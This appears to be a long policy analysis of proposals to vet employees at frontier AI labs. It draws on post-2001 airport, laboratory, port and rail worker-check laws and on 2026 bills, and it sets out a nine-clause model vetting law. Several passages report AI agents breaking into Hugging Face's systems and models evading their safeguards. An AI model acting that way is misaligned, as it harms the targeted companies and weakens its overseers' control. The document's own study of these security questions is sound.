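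In a short section of an October 2006 spending bill, Congress required the Department of Homeland Security to set security standards for high-risk plants, but let the companies choose how to meet them. The section did not mention background checks, which the department added in its rules of April 2007. Plants could check a worker's identity, criminal history and right to work, but only the government could search for terrorist ties, and it did not start doing so until December 2015. The programme's legal authority ran out in July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked a quick vote in the Senate.

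Vetting of rail and transit workers was also delayed for years. Bombers killed about 190 people on trains in Madrid in March 2004, and 52 on London's underground trains and a bus in July 2005. In August 2007 Congress ordered a check of frontline rail and transit workers, in a large act based on the 9/11 Commission's recommendations. The check covered only the terrorist watchlist and immigration status, and Congress named the Coast Guard's 2006 name check at ports as the model. Congress gave the government a year, but TSA did not propose a rule until May 2023, almost 16 years after the act.

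| | Event | Existing proposal | Bill that carried it | Terms for likely opponents | Time from 11 September 2001 to law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airports | Hijackings | FBI checks of new applicants | Aviation security bill | None needed | 2 months |
| Laboratories | Anthrax letters | Registration of all laboratories with select agents | Bioterrorism bill | Prompt decisions and a review for scientists | 9 months |
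| Ports | Hijackings | Worker checks in a bill on port crime | Port security bill | Waiver and appeal for dockworkers | 14 months |
| Chemical plants | Hijackings | Corzine's security bill | Spending bill | Companies choose their own security measures | 5 years |
| Rail and transit | Madrid and London bombings | Name check used at ports | 9/11 Commission bill | No list of disqualifying crimes | Almost 6 years |

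By the time Congress acted in these cases, four conditions were in place:

1. An event had made the wider subject urgent. It did not have to involve the workers themselves. The September 11 hijackers were passengers, and nobody had attacked an American port.
2. Someone had already written a proposal for checks, or at least for securing the sites.
3. Leaders in Congress wanted to pass a larger bill that could carry the proposal.
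4. The groups best able to block the bill had accepted its terms or had no strong reason to fight it.

A chemical security proposal followed within two months of September 11, but it took another five years to find a suitable bill and terms that the companies would accept. Bargaining may therefore matter as much as the shock. Even after a law passes, an agency can leave a duty undone for years, as happened with rail.

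The five cases are limited evidence that these conditions lead to a law. Congress passed a law in all of them, so they do not show how often the same conditions fail to produce one. All five also go back at least partly to one attack, and a list drawn from these cases is bound to fit them. The Justice Department's 2006 proposal to give private employers access to FBI checks was detailed, but there was no urgent event or bill behind it, and Congress never adopted it in general form. That failure fits the list, but it is only one case, so the list works better as a checklist for a bill's supporters than as a way to predict whether the bill will pass.

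### The events of 2026

In January a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China, according to the Indian business newspaper Mint. The 2024 indictment alleged that he joined Google in 2019 and began copying files in 2022, so a check at hiring would probably have found nothing. His case better supports repeated checks and monitoring of what employees copy.

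In early October the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of researching how to build an audio recorder and hiding one behind a television in an executive conference room. Searches reportedly turned up similar components and photographs of another room where staff held sensitive meetings. OpenAI dismissed him after the arrest. Mint's account does not mention any foreign government involvement.

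The accused engineer is a Saudi citizen and a lawful permanent U.S. resident. Deemed export rules treat permanent residents like citizens, so they would not have restricted him. The laboratory law's nationality bar would not have covered him either. If the allegations are true, a federal check would have helped only if some agency already had information about him. The alleged target was conversation, so a law covering only people who can copy model weights might also have missed him.

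Theft of model weights may be a weak focusing event even when it does great damage. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the company may not notice for months, and it may tell the FBI long before it tells the public. The anthrax letter forced a Senate office building to close, but a theft of weights closes no buildings, and the harm may appear only when a rival uses the stolen model.

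The incidents that most alarmed Congress in 2026 involved AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* describes a September letter in which ten representatives from both parties called incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta "warning shots". The representatives complained that OpenAI had been unaware of the Hugging Face attack for roughly a week, and asked House leaders to take up bills on oversight, security and transparency.

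Vetting OpenAI's employees would not have stopped its agents. Incidents like this are a reason for independent tests, limits on what agents can reach, and a reliable way to shut them down. Congress required vetting for airport mechanics after passengers hijacked aircraft, so a bill can pass even if its remedy is a poor match for the event that prompted it. But in 2001 there was a general demand for security that covered passengers, bags and workers. Supporters of AI vetting would have to explain why a failure of the models justifies checks on people. Their best argument is probably that an employee who can disable a model's safeguards may be as dangerous as one who can steal the model.

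### S. 5601 and the Banks letter

The pending bill closest to the subject is S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026. Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced it on 29 September, and it went to the Senate Armed Services Committee.

According to The Vanguard USA (2026), a company would have to meet both parts of a test before the bill covered it:

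- **Contracts.** Its Pentagon contracts for AI systems, or for services that rely on them, add up to $100 million or more. Contracts that it is still seeking count too.
- **Scale.** Together with its affiliates, it spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the three years before the contract. A company that spent less still qualifies if it uses a model that such a big spender developed or controls.

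The bill's second part covers frontier developers and contractors that build on their models. Within 180 days of enactment, the Defense Secretary would have to issue rules requiring these companies to report their policies on personnel vetting, insider threats, access controls and supply chains, and to explain how they prevent theft of and tampering with their models and weights. They would also have to disclose who has access to the weights, and past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted without a prompt (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

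The companies would submit this information with any bid for a contract. After that, several clocks would run:

| Deadline | Duty |
|---|---|
| Every 90 days or less | The company certifies that its information is still accurate |
| 72 hours | The company reports anything that presents an acute national security risk, such as stolen weights |
| Seven days | The company reports a material weakness or worrying behaviour in a model, counted from when it finds that the issue is material |
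| Seven days after a 72-hour notice | The Defense Secretary informs the House and Senate Armed Services committees |

The bill also provides for voluntary guidance on insider threats and a report to Congress within a year.

S. 5601 would require a company to describe its vetting but not to vet anyone. A lab that only telephoned two references could comply by saying so. The Pentagon might then buy from another company, which would put real pressure on the lab. But the lab still could not obtain FBI records, and no official could bar an engineer from accessing the model weights. A developer with little Pentagon business and no plans for more would have nothing to report.

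The bill could still help a later vetting law by supplying evidence. Congress has no public count of the lab employees who can copy weights, or of attempts to steal them. Regular reports would begin to provide this information for the covered companies. Through the 72-hour rule, Congress might also learn of a theft that a company would otherwise have handled quietly.

On 7 October Banks wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth and to Russell Vought, the White House budget director. The Indian news agency IANS reports that he warned about insiders who could reveal military uses of AI, steal weights or insert backdoors, which are hidden ways to compromise a system. He cited the Google conviction as an example. Banks accepted that the leading companies already had security programmes, but argued that they could not deal with the threat alone.

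He wanted the Pentagon to find out what counter-intelligence measures the developers had, which assets they considered most sensitive, and how they controlled employee access. He also asked for an assessment of gaps and a briefing on the staff and money the Pentagon needed. As IANS describes it, the letter proposed closer oversight and information sharing but no binding requirement.

### Other bills that might carry a vetting duty

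The annual defence bill is the most obvious vehicle for a vetting law, because Congress passes one every year and has already used it for AI security. In June, Jackson (2026), a Texas Republican, offered *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* to the House's fiscal 2027 version. It would require the Pentagon to issue guidance for AI contractors on personnel vetting, access controls and monitoring, and to identify the jobs that need stronger security. The guidance would be explicitly voluntary. The Pentagon would report to Congress by July 2028 and could recommend new legal powers, so even if the amendment became law, a Pentagon proposal for compulsory checks might not arrive until then.

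The Congressional Record shows that Banks also joined Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, in filing an amendment to the Senate version on collaboration against adversarial threats and AI security risks. The Senate took no action on it at the time.

The contents of the defence bill were still unsettled in mid-November. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) attributed this mainly to disagreements over total defence spending and Iran. Senator Tim Kaine, quoted in Defense Daily's *Kaine*, expected the defence policy and spending bills to "get resolved at the same time". Those disputes leave negotiators little time for a new vetting scheme, though they might add a short reporting clause.

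The FRONTIER Act has more support than S. 5601, with 11 co-sponsors from both parties. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in June. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. The law firm's summary mentions no duty to vet staff. The bill could still affect staff indirectly, because it would let the Commerce Secretary restrict a developer's "internal use" of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Such an order could limit which employees may use the model, as the June letter to Anthropic did, without requiring any of them to be vetted.

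Most of the other live proposals would also regulate models or provide advice. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would have the NSA review powerful models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act would have the NSA write a security playbook that would not bind the labs. The playbook would cover insider threats and the protection of model weights, according to FedScoop's *Lawmakers seek NSA playbook on AI security under bipartisan bill*.

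ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes four further bills on federal networks, infrastructure and expertise. One would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including those linked to AI. The board could not punish anyone, but it might eventually establish whether an insider had contributed to an incident.

Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would impose criminal penalties on individual employees of AI companies who deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards, according to Crowell & Moring. Such penalties might deter an employee, but they would not help a company decide beforehand whom to trust.

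The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft, would prevent states from enforcing their own laws on AI development for three years, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). Depending on the final wording, it might also close off an alternative to a federal vetting law by stopping California from passing the kind of statute that opens FBI criminal records to a state agency.

According to the available summaries, none of these bills would require a federal check on lab employees. AI therefore lacks the second condition, a written proposal. An idea for a framework would still have to be turned into a text that names the records to search and the grounds for refusal.

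### Who supports vetting and who might oppose it

Banks told Vincent that the Pentagon needed better visibility to stop insider threats. Gillibrand worried more that the Pentagon was adopting powerful AI without adequate guardrails. They could both support the same reporting bill, but a bill limited to staff checks would address his concern more than hers.

Humans First, a conservative-led group that wants stronger AI safeguards, has gone further on foreign staff by proposing visa restrictions. In October, Gold (2026) reported on the group's "America First AI Policy" platform in *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*. The group's chair, Amy Kremer, warned that a spy could learn useful things without stealing a model, such as what a company was working on and who its partners were. That is a fair argument for protecting more than the weights. But visa restrictions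 would do little about citizens or permanent residents, and they could keep out many researchers who pose no threat.

The Trump administration has been inconsistent. Officials reportedly considered barring foreign staff from frontier models, but industry resistance kept the idea out of the June executive order, according to Just Security. That same month, the administration offered labs help with vetting, then temporarily cut off Anthropic's foreign employees.

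The President's general hostility to AI regulation is a further obstacle. In September he called fears about the technology a "hoax", according to FedScoop. Officials have tried to reconcile that position with concern about China. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, they were considering a disclosure rule partly because it would discourage companies from using Chinese models while imposing no new restrictions. A vetting bill would stand a better chance with this administration if it were presented as a measure against Chinese espionage rather than as part of a wider AI safety law, but presenting it that way could lose Democratic votes.

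The labs do not appear to have taken a clear public position on compulsory federal checks, and we can't infer from their resistance to a ban on foreign staff whether they would oppose vetting. Vetting could help them, because the government can search files that they cannot, but delay would be a serious drawback. In 2004 the FBI normally took up to 45 days to clear a laboratory worker, and an AI researcher with several offers might not wait that long. If every frontier developer in the United States faced the same delay, they would lose fewer recruits to each other, but foreign companies and smaller American ones would still have an advantage.

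Just Security supports risk-based vetting as an alternative to exclusion, partly for legal reasons. If an employee tests whether an unreleased model can help someone make a biological weapon, the model's answers may contain export-controlled information. A lab could therefore face an export problem with a foreign tester even when the model itself is not export-controlled. With a published framework, the company would know which checks it needed before assigning the work. But companies know best which jobs are sensitive, and they have a reason to put as many jobs as possible in the lowest tier, so government inspectors would have to review those classifications.

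Critics of tighter immigration rules have strong evidence that AI companies depend on foreign talent. Brookings' *Trump's immigration policies may threaten American AI leadership* cites the National Foundation for American Policy, which found that immigrants or their children had founded or co-founded 77 percent of the top US AI companies. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios was asked at a July 2025 event about recruiting the world's best AI talent, and according to Lawfare he talked mostly about electricians and other skilled trades. Foreign researchers who already doubt that they are welcome may be unwilling to undergo a federal investigation as well.

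Supporters can reply that a check with published grounds and a deadline is better for a foreign researcher than a sudden ban based on nationality. This is persuasive only if the check replaces some existing restrictions, because a researcher who needs a visa, an export licence and a new federal approval would be worse off than now.

Civil-liberties groups would have reason to worry about profiling. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage, and ended it after critics argued that it treated people with Chinese backgrounds unfairly. Courts acquitted some of the academics charged under the initiative, and prosecutors dropped other cases. A vetting law could reduce the risk of profiling by requiring the same check for citizens and foreigners who have the same access. Some risk would remain, because intelligence files may contain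 more about people with relatives in China, and officials may read an innocent family contact as suspicious.

Another objection is that vetting could be used against employees who criticise their own company, as several AI researchers have done publicly. The Coast Guard's questions in the 1950s and 1960s show how a security check can become an inquiry into someone's opinions. Congress could forbid officials to refuse someone because of lawful speech or whistleblowing, and let a judge outside the agency review the case. Those protections would help less if the company quietly moved a critic to another team before the government made its decision.

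Opposition to the law would also depend on which agency does the vetting. According to FedScoop, the American Civil Liberties Union sued the NSA in 2024 for records about its use of AI. The ACLU would probably object to the NSA investigating American employees. Giving the work to the FBI would answer part of that objection, since the FBI already runs such checks for laboratories.

Lab staff have no obvious group to bargain for them as unions did for port workers. Few AI researchers belong to unions, and those on temporary visas cannot vote. The companies would probably press for fast decisions, but they have less reason to lobby for waivers for people they can replace. Congress might therefore give AI workers weaker protections than it gave dockworkers unless civil-liberties groups or the employees themselves ask for better ones.

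### The next Congress

The November election gave Democrats control of both the House and the Senate, by wide margins according to Legal 500. Trump remains President, so a vetting law needs his signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. If S. 5601 has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027, it expires, and Banks and Gillibrand would have to reintroduce it.

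AI was a major issue in the election. In one exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. New members will arrive with promises on AI, but many of these concern electricity, jobs or the models themselves. Votes against data centres don't show that voters want FBI checks on engineers.

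A vetting law can pass under divided government. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2006, and nine months later President Bush signed checks on rail and transit workers into law. Those checks were a small part of a popular act, which passed the Senate by 85 votes to 8. An AI check would likewise have its best chance as a small part of a bill that the President and Congress both wanted for other reasons.

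Committee leaders could help or obstruct an AI vetting bill. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, who has published a broad AI framework, may become chairman of the Intelligence Committee, a natural place to discuss counter-intelligence checks. The judiciary committees handle FBI records, so a bill might also need support from members who know little about model security. A single senator can also block an attempt to pass a bill without debate. Senator Rand Paul did this in 2023 to a bill renewing the chemical programme. Mint reports that in September 2026 he also blocked a bill to require off switches for AI systems, because he objected to regulating a whole industry that way.

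A reporting duty like the one in S. 5601 looks more likely in 2027 than compulsory vetting because it costs companies less and already has sponsors from both parties. A public case of an employee stealing a frontier model could quickly make compulsory vetting more likely, as the anthrax letters did for laboratories. The armed services committees usually write their annual bills in the spring and early summer, so anyone who wants a vetting clause in the fiscal 2028 bill should have a draft ready before then.

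## A worked draft of an AI vetting law

No AI bill before Congress in early December 2026 appears to require a federal check on lab staff, so a drafter would have to write that requirement from scratch. The nine clauses below are an illustration, not a recommendation. Each comes in two versions, based where possible on an earlier law or a current bill.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious bills on frontier AI, and all three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department. In this draft, "the department" therefore means Commerce. Commerce decides who may have access, and the FBI searches the records, as it does for laboratories.

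### Clause 1: which developers the law covers

- Option A: The law covers a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Over the past three years the company and its affiliates must also have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- Option B: The law covers a company that trains models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

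An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, and 10²⁶ is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Option A copies the middle of three tiers in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July. The lowest tier has only the computing test. The highest requires more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that the highest tier would cover roughly five companies. Trahan has since announced a revised bill, which may change these figures.

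Option B comes from the framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the company later circulated a draft bill in Congress and told Reuters that the bill represented the framework's proposals. The law firm Baker Botts also uses the framework in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) to explain which companies the bill is meant to cover.

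Both tests mention $1 billion, but FRONTIER counts it over three years and Anthropic over one. FRONTIER also requires revenue and spending together, while Anthropic accepts either. Four invented companies show the effect:

| Company | Largest training run | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revenue; spends $2 billion a year on AI | 2 × 10²⁶ | Not covered | Covered |
| Earns $100 million a year; spends $400 million | 2 × 10²⁶ | Covered | Not covered |
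| Earns $600 million a year from AI; spends $200 million | 2 × 10²⁶ | Not covered | Covered |
| Earns $2 billion a year from AI; spends $2 billion | 5 × 10²⁵ | Not covered | Covered |

A start-up without a product matters most for vetting because it can still hold weights worth stealing. The draft that preceded FRONTIER applied to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. *Congress moves at tech pace* says FRONTIER fixed that draft's failure to cover a rich lab with no revenue. The fix is partial, because such a lab would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents but would not reach the middle tier until its revenue passed $50 million.

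Option A has the advantage of sparing small companies. Representative Scott Franklin praises the bill for focusing on a handful of developers and leaving start-ups alone in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Obernolte's office. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) makes a different case for a spending test. It argues that some of a developer's risks are unrelated to any one model, such as how it handles secret training methods and whether it watches for sabotage by insiders. That argument applies well to vetting, since an employee may work on several models in a year.

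A test based on a particular model's sales would work badly for vetting, because a lab's newest, unreleased weights have earned nothing. The AI Kill Switch Act includes such a test, covering systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

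Congress would also have to decide who can change the thresholds. Under FRONTIER, officials review them every two years but may only raise them. Anthropic wants a review at least once a year and expects that dangerous models may need less computing power in future. If that happens, a threshold that can only rise will miss some of them. The lawyer Charlie Bullock, quoted in TheZvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, considers rulemaking powers very strong in FRONTIER and almost nonexistent in Anthropic's bill. A vetting law could follow the laboratory law, under which officials review the list every two years and may lengthen or shorten it.

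CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the European Union sets lower thresholds than US bills do and can also designate a smaller model directly. A US law could use designation to cover an unusually capable small model, but after *Robel* it would need clear standards for doing so.

A vetting bill should also avoid a drafting error in FRONTIER, which numbers its definitions but refers to them by letter elsewhere. The port law's waiver clause has a similar error.

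### Clause 2: which access needs approval

- Option A: A person needs approval before he can copy the weights of a covered model, or give himself or anyone else the ability to copy them.
- Option B: A person also needs approval before he can change the code that trains a covered model, or use such a model before its release or with its safeguards reduced.

Option A follows the laboratory law, which ties the check to a dangerous material. The second half of Option A adapts the airport rule for managers who approve other people's badges. Option B is closer to the port law, which allows a card for people with security-sensitive information as well as for those who enter secure areas. Both options apply to a "person" rather than an "employee", so they cover contractors, outside evaluators and data-centre staff.

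At a lab the roles sort roughly like this:

| Role | What a disloyal person could do | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can copy weights, such as an engineer who loads models onto servers | Take the whole model | Yes | Yes |
| Administers training clusters, the linked computers on which models learn | Give himself access to the weights, or turn off the logs | Yes | Yes |
| Changes training code | Insert a backdoor or leak training methods | Only if he can also reach the weights | Yes |
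| Only uses the model | Reveal what it can do, or collect its answers to train a copy | No | Only before release or with reduced safeguards |

Labs already sort their staff in a similar way. In 2025, Anthropic's security policy separated insiders who could use systems that process weights, or could request temporary access to those systems, from those who could not. It makes sense to include people who can request access, because a cluster administrator may have no weights on his laptop but could obtain them in an afternoon. Job titles don't reliably show who has access, since one "research engineer" may be able to download a model while another can only send it questions.

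Option A would give labs a reason to improve security, because a lab that gave fewer people access to its weights would have fewer people to vet. In 2024, the research organisation RAND advised labs to limit how many people have access and to keep weights on a small number of monitored systems. A lab can also require a second person to approve each copy, or limit how fast data can leave the cluster. Those measures make theft harder even for someone who has passed the check.

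Option B covers people who could do serious damage without stealing a file. Anthropic's framework would require developers to protect their training infrastructure and internal development processes as well as the weights, and to test their defences against insiders who might take algorithmic secrets. Evaluations, which *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* adds to the list of sensitive work, may expose testers to dangerous answers that no customer will ever get.

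Option B is too broad. Lab staff commonly use unreleased models for everyday work, so the clause could cover nearly everyone with a company account, including marketing copywriters. A drafter could limit the clause to versions with reduced safeguards, which would still cover the evaluators.

If Congress left vetting to the labs, it would be relying on promises they can change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, for example, is voluntary and now in its third version.

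### Clause 3: which records the FBI searches

- Option A: The FBI searches criminal, immigration and terrorism records.
- Option B: The FBI also searches counter-intelligence records, solely to find out whether the person meets a ground for refusal in clause 4. Any agency that holds such records must answer within 15 days.

Option A is roughly the port check. It's quick to build because the agencies already know how to run it, and it would find the impostor whose fingerprints belong to a convicted fraudster. Option B follows the laboratory law, including its limit on the purpose of the search. The 15-day limit, which has no precedent in the three laws, addresses the delays the FBI had in 2004 while it waited for other offices to run their searches.

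An AI law with only Option A would do little to address foreign espionage. Option B would draw on counter-intelligence files, but these contain rumours and half-finished inquiries, and the agency that wrote them may refuse to let anyone use them, to protect a source. The department could then receive a warning that it can't explain to the applicant. Under either option, the FBI should keep checking for new arrests for as long as the person has access. Under Option B, it should also keep checking for new intelligence reports.

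### Clause 4: grounds for refusal

- Option A: The department must refuse anyone convicted in the past ten years of espionage, theft of trade secrets, export-control crimes or computer intrusion, unless it grants a waiver. It may refuse or limit access for anyone whom a federal agency reasonably suspects of working for a foreign power, or of trying to obtain weights for an unauthorised person.
- Option B: The department may refuse anyone whom it considers likely to misuse access, after weighing his conduct, finances and foreign contacts.

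Option A combines the airport law's list of disqualifying crimes and ten-year limit with the laboratory law's ground for excluding suspected foreign agents, and adds theft for a private competitor. Option B resembles the guidelines for security clearances. The port law has a similarly open-ended ground for exclusion, but only for terrorism risks.

The two options differ most over someone who has done nothing wrong but might come under pressure. Suppose a Chinese engineer in San Francisco has parents in Shanghai, and the security police there have visited them twice. Option A lets him work because he is not an agent of anyone, while Option B lets the department refuse him because of the visits. Option B might prevent a theft, but it would also give him a strong reason to hide the visits.

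A third option is to limit what a person can do alone, for example by requiring a colleague to approve every transfer of model weights. The laboratory law already allows limited access for people who meet its grounds for suspicion. Either version should also bar the department from refusing someone solely because of nationality, lawful speech or whistleblowing.

### A recruited spy with a clean record

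The checks of 2001 and 2002 look mainly for crimes and links to terrorism. They work when a dangerous person is already known to the police or an intelligence agency. A foreign intelligence service that wants model weights has good reason to choose someone who isn't, or to approach an employee after he has passed the check.

By the end of 2004 the FBI had processed nearly 13,000 laboratory applications and identified one agent of a foreign power. Nobody knows whether it missed any others. The former Google engineer in the 2024 indictment allegedly began copying files about three years after he joined, so even a perfect check on his first day might have found nothing.

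Criminal records also won't reveal whether a foreign intelligence service is using a personal relationship to reach an employee. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes press reports that US officials believed a Chinese intelligence asset had formed a close relationship with a senior executive at an American chip company. The reports are based on officials' conclusions rather than a court finding, but this kind of approach is old and well known.

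The labs' own defences have had the same gap. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the stronger measures the company adopted, partly to protect weights from theft, when it released Claude Opus 4. Under its policy at the time, the company committed to robust controls against basic insider risk but put "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" out of scope for that level, as quoted in *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*. So a company with a serious security programme did not claim it could stop a spy among its own staff. Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026, so this is not evidence of what it does now.

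More searching would help, at a price:

| Added check | What it might reveal | Time | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire on foreign contacts, travel and outside income | Undisclosed ties, if other records contradict the answers | A few hours for the applicant | Moderate: he must describe relatives and friends |
| Interviews with the applicant, colleagues and neighbours | Grievances, debts, unexplained behaviour | Often months | High: other people learn about the inquiry |
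| Continuing checks of finances and travel | Changes after he is hired | Little delay at the start | High: the government watches for as long as he has access |
| Monitoring of what he copies at work | The theft itself | No delay | Moderate to high, depending on whether the lab also reads messages |

A careful spy can lie on a questionnaire, but the lie may be easier to prove than the spying, and it gives the employer a reason to remove him. Interviews are weakest for recent immigrants, whose former neighbours may live where American investigators can't go. Monitoring of copying seems to fit the threat best because it doesn't depend on prior suspicion, though it won't stop someone who memorises a training method.

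Even a good check would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose five spies work among 20,000 employees, and a check catches 80 percent of spies and wrongly flags 2 percent of everyone else. It would flag four spies and about 400 innocent employees, so only about one in 100 flagged people would be a spy. A flag should therefore lead to a closer look before anyone is dismissed.

There is still a decent argument for the basic check. It forces a foreign intelligence service to find a recruit with no suspicious history, which takes time and may produce worse recruits. But nobody knows how much spying it deters.

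### Clause 5: remedies

- Option A: A person may correct his record or ask the department for a waiver within 60 days. If the department refuses the waiver, he may ask an administrative law judge to review the decision.
- Option B: A person may demand an expedited hearing at which the department must justify the refusal, and may then go to a federal court. If the evidence is secret, he receives a summary.

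Option A copies the port law. It would cost little, and the port law worked for most of the dockworkers who used it. Option B combines the laboratory law's rules on secret evidence with FRONTIER's treatment of companies. Under that bill, a developer whose model the government has suspended can get an expedited hearing, where the Commerce Secretary bears the burden of justifying the order, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. Anthropic's draft would protect companies even more. A court would have to decide every question "without deference" to the department, according to Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026).

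If a company gets that protection for its model, it would be odd to give a researcher less for his career. A waiver is also little use to someone the government only suspects, because he has no conviction to waive. Congress could use Option A for convictions and Option B for suspicion. Hearings take time, so the law might also require the employer to keep paying the researcher, and give him other work, until the first decision on his appeal.

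### Clause 6: fees

- Option A: The employer pays a fee that covers the cost of the check, including appeals.
- Option B: Congress pays.

Option A charges a fee, as the airport law does, and Option B uses public funding, as the laboratory law does. Fee revenue grows with the number of applicants, which suits an industry that hires quickly. Public funding keeps the department from depending financially on companies it must sometimes refuse. It also helps small evaluators, some of them charities, whose staff would need approval to test unreleased models, although Option A could exempt them from the fee.

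### Clause 7: deadline

- Option A: The department issues a binding interim rule within 180 days. New staff need approval from the ninth month after enactment and existing staff from the fifteenth. Anyone whose complete application is still pending in the fifteenth month keeps provisional access.
- Option B: The department proposes a rule and takes comments. Enforcement begins at each company once the department can process its applications within 45 days.

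Option A follows the laboratory timetable, including the provisional access that CDC had to create in 2003. Option B adapts the port law, which the government began to enforce in stages as ports became ready. Option B avoids a backlog, but an agency could postpone the law indefinitely by never declaring itself ready.

The deadlines in current AI bills are optimistic, given that the port card rule took more than four years. FRONTIER allows 180 days for its main rules and requires public comment on all of them. The AI Kill Switch Act allows 90 days for its rules, according to Broadband Breakfast. A drafter who wants a 180-day limit should probably let the department take comments after the rule is in force.

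The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the definitions in the draft that preceded FRONTIER largely matched those in recent state laws. If a vetting law used similar terms, many companies would already know whether it covered them.

### Clause 8: penalties

- Option A: A company that gives someone access without approval pays up to $500,000, and an individual who breaks the rules pays up to $250,000.
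- Option B: A company pays up to $1 million per violation for each day that the violation continues.

Option A uses the maximum civil penalties that Congress set for laboratories in 2002. These could deter a university, but a company that only just met FRONTIER's highest tier would spend about $9 million a day on AI, so a $500,000 penalty would equal little more than an hour of that spending. Option B uses FRONTIER's ordinary civil penalty. For a company at the bottom of the bill's middle tier, which would spend an average of about $900,000 a day on AI, one violation could cost more than its whole AI budget.

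Anthropic proposes penalties that rise with repeated violations and with global revenue, which would reduce this difference. For violations of emergency orders, FRONTIER sets penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day and makes wilful violations a crime, according to Rep. Trahan's office. A vetting law could reserve similar penalties for a company that knowingly lets a refused person access the weights, since filing a form late deserves a much smaller penalty.

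### Clause 9: expiry

- Option A: The law has no end date, but the department reports every two years on refusals, delays and successful appeals.
- Option B: The law ends after five years unless Congress renews it. If it ends, the government deletes the fingerprints within 90 days.

The worker checks in the three laws of 2001 and 2002 have no end date and are still in force. The chemical security programme is the precedent for Option B, but it also shows that option's risk, because the programme's checks for terrorist ties ended when it lapsed in 2023.

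An end date makes more sense for AI than for ports, because lab jobs could change completely in five years. If an AI agent administers the training cluster, a fingerprint check on the person who used to do it would serve no purpose. Congress could also end only the broader parts of clause 2 after five years and keep the check on people who can copy weights.

### A calculation for five companies

No frontier developer appears to publish how many people can reach its weights. Total headcounts are of limited use, because Google and Meta employ huge numbers of people who have nothing to do with frontier AI, while press reports put OpenAI and Anthropic in the thousands. The calculation below therefore rests on assumptions:

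- The law covers five companies, the estimate for FRONTIER's highest tier.
- Each has 4,000 people working on frontier AI in the United States, including contractors.
- At each company, 300 people can copy weights or administer clusters, and another 700 can change training code.
- Forty percent are foreign nationals, including permanent residents. The 70 percent estimate for leading researchers would be too high, because it counts many citizens.
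- The fee is $125, as for the port card.

The narrow definition is Option A of clause 2. The middle column adds only people who change training code. The broad definition is Option B, assuming that everyone uses unreleased models. Two of the speeds are those of the FBI unit that vetted laboratory workers in 2003, before and after it lost its borrowed staff. The third is that of the airports in 2002, which processed about 64,000 people a month.

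| | Narrow | With training code | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| People covered | 1,500 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Foreign nationals | 600 | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Total fees | $187,500 | $625,000 | $2.5 million |
| Time at 500 a month | 3 months | 10 months | 40 months |
| Time at 1,200 a month | 5 weeks | 4 months | 17 months |
| Time at the airports' speed | Less than a day | 2 to 3 days | 10 days |

These times start when the FBI is ready to process applications, which in 2003 was ten months after the Bioterrorism Act became law. The airports' speed is unrealistic for an AI law because hundreds of badge offices shared the work and the check covered only criminal history. The laboratory unit is a better guide. It finished an average of about 630 applications a month between mid-April 2003 and the end of 2004.

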